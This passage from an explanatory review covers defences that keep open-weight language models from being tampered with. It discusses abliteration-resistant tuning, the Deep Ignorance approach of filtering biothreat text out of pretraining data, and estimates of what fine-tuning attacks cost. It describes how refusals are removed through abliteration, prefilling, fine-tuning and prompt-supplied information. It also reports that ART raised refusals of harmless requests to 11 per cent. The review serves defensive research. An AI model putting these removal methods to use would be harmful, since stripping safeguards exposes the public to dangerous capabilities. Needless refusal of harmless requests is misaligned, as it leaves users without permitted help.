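Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. In each round, the program finds the simulated edit that best restores harmful answers. It then changes the original weights so that the edited model would be worse at producing those answers, while a second term in the training objective preserves refusals.

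On Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent, but combining abliteration with prefilling raised the rate to 67 per cent. With ART, the model also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none.

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 76.8 per cent of requests with ART and 76.6 per cent without it. Adding ART to TAR produced the best overall result in the study, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43 per cent of the time and abliteration 67 per cent. Because the training included abliteration, these results are weak evidence of how well ART would resist types of attack not used in training.

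### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

These defences all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed that material from the pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

A first filter flagged documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms associated with biological threats. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main training stage. In a gentler version, a small AI model read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, even when this second check was used throughout.

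Testing the models' ignorance of biology was hard because someone could score 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test that didn't show the choices together, so the models couldn't compare them. On this test, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the strictly filtered one 24.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. Their average scores on general tests were 56.1 and 55.5 per cent respectively.

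The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subjects, making two passes for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information that the researchers put in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and supplied each question with the summary that contained its answer. The filtered models used these summaries well, as did the unfiltered one. A person could therefore get around the filtering with a search tool, without changing the weights.

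O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could read the search results without the model, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring if the user only needs a fact, since a capable model may be able to explain difficult papers to a beginner or combine details from many of them.

Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal representations of dangerous text, made it harder for the model to use the summaries, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack. But none of the models resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned them and then supplied the information in the prompt.

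The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and added the altered papers to the later stage of training. This worked no better than filtering, and further training on the false papers often increased the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

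These results come from models weaker than other open models of the same size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering dangerous material from their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Why suppressed and absent knowledge fail differently

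Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts about a dangerous subject, and its developer has trained it to refuse questions about all of them. An attacker fine-tunes it on 64 harmful questions and answers. The other 936 facts are still in its weights, so the model only has to learn to answer, and this behavior can spread to the whole subject.

If the developer had removed all 1,000 facts from the training data, the same 64 examples would teach the model 64 facts, plus anything it could infer from them. The attacker would have to find and supply the rest. This takes expertise as well as computing power, since someone who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell whether the training material is correct or complete.

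Fine-tuning on harmless text provides good evidence for this distinction. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The dangerous knowledge must have remained in the weights, since the new text could hardly have supplied it. The filtered models did not gain this knowledge from the same training.

The advantage shifts from filtered models to models with suppressed knowledge when the prompt contains the missing information. A filtered model can use information about an unfamiliar subject because its general skills are intact. A model with suppressed knowledge may refuse or give a confused response even when the answer is in the prompt.

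Filtering also works less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that a model needs no specialized knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent such behaviour.

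A larger model may also reconstruct some missing facts from related ones. A filter that works for a model with seven billion parameters might therefore be less effective for a much larger one, even if it removes the same documents.

### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

A number of steps is not a price, because steps differ in size. The usual estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is

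*C* = 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed. For an attack of *N* steps with *b* tokens in each, *D* = *Nb*. Doubling the size of each batch doubles the cost of a step, although the attacker may then need fewer of them.

In the Deep Ignorance tests, each step processed up to 32,768 tokens, and the attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps cost about $200, or roughly $6 per GPU-hour. The table applies that price to training the same model from scratch.

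| | Attack on the filtered model | Training the model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion |
| GPU-hours | 34 | 15,632 |
| Cost at $6 per GPU-hour | About $200 | About $94,000 |

The attack took about 0.2 per cent as many GPU-hours as the original training. The 500 steps that TAR resists would cost around $10 if they were the same size. These costs would not deter even an amateur with a modest budget. The step counts are also just the lengths of the attacks the researchers tried, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

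An attacker may spend more on data than on computing. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. The cost of data is a better argument for filtering than the number of training steps, but it applies only to knowledge that is hard to find. If thousands of public papers cover a subject, the attacker needs to select and download them, and a capable AI agent could do much of that work. Once one attacker has altered the model, other people can use that copy for free.

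Larger models cost more to fine-tune. If an attack on a model with 70 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens, it would cost about ten times as much, or $2,000. Nobody seems to have measured whether it would. The essay, which knows of no published measurements of how tamper resistance grows with size, suggests the formula

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub>(*P*/*P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *C* is now the attack's cost in dollars, *C*<sub>0</sub> is its known cost for a model with *P*<sub>0</sub> parameters, and *k* describes how quickly the cost grows. If *k* is 1, the cost grows in proportion to size. If larger models need fewer examples to learn a subject, *k* could be less than 1.

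Computing also gets cheaper. The essay uses estimates that each year hardware gives 1.4 times as much performance per dollar and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three, which together make training about 4.2 times cheaper. A developer who wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 three years from now would need it to cost about $27,000 today if only hardware improves, or $740,000 if algorithms improve too. The faster rate probably overstates the decline for fine-tuning, since better algorithms for training new models do not necessarily help someone altering an existing one. Even $27,000 is 135 times the $200 cost of the Deep Ignorance attack on a model with seven billion parameters, and an attack on a model with 700 billion would cost that much only if *k* were at least 1.07.

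The cost of training a comparable model limits what any of these defences can achieve. If removing a safeguard cost more than $94,000 in the example above, it would be cheaper for an attacker to train a new model without the safeguard. If another developer had published a similar model with ordinary refusals and no filtering, few attackers would have to spend even that much, because they could download that model for free and remove the refusals by fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples.
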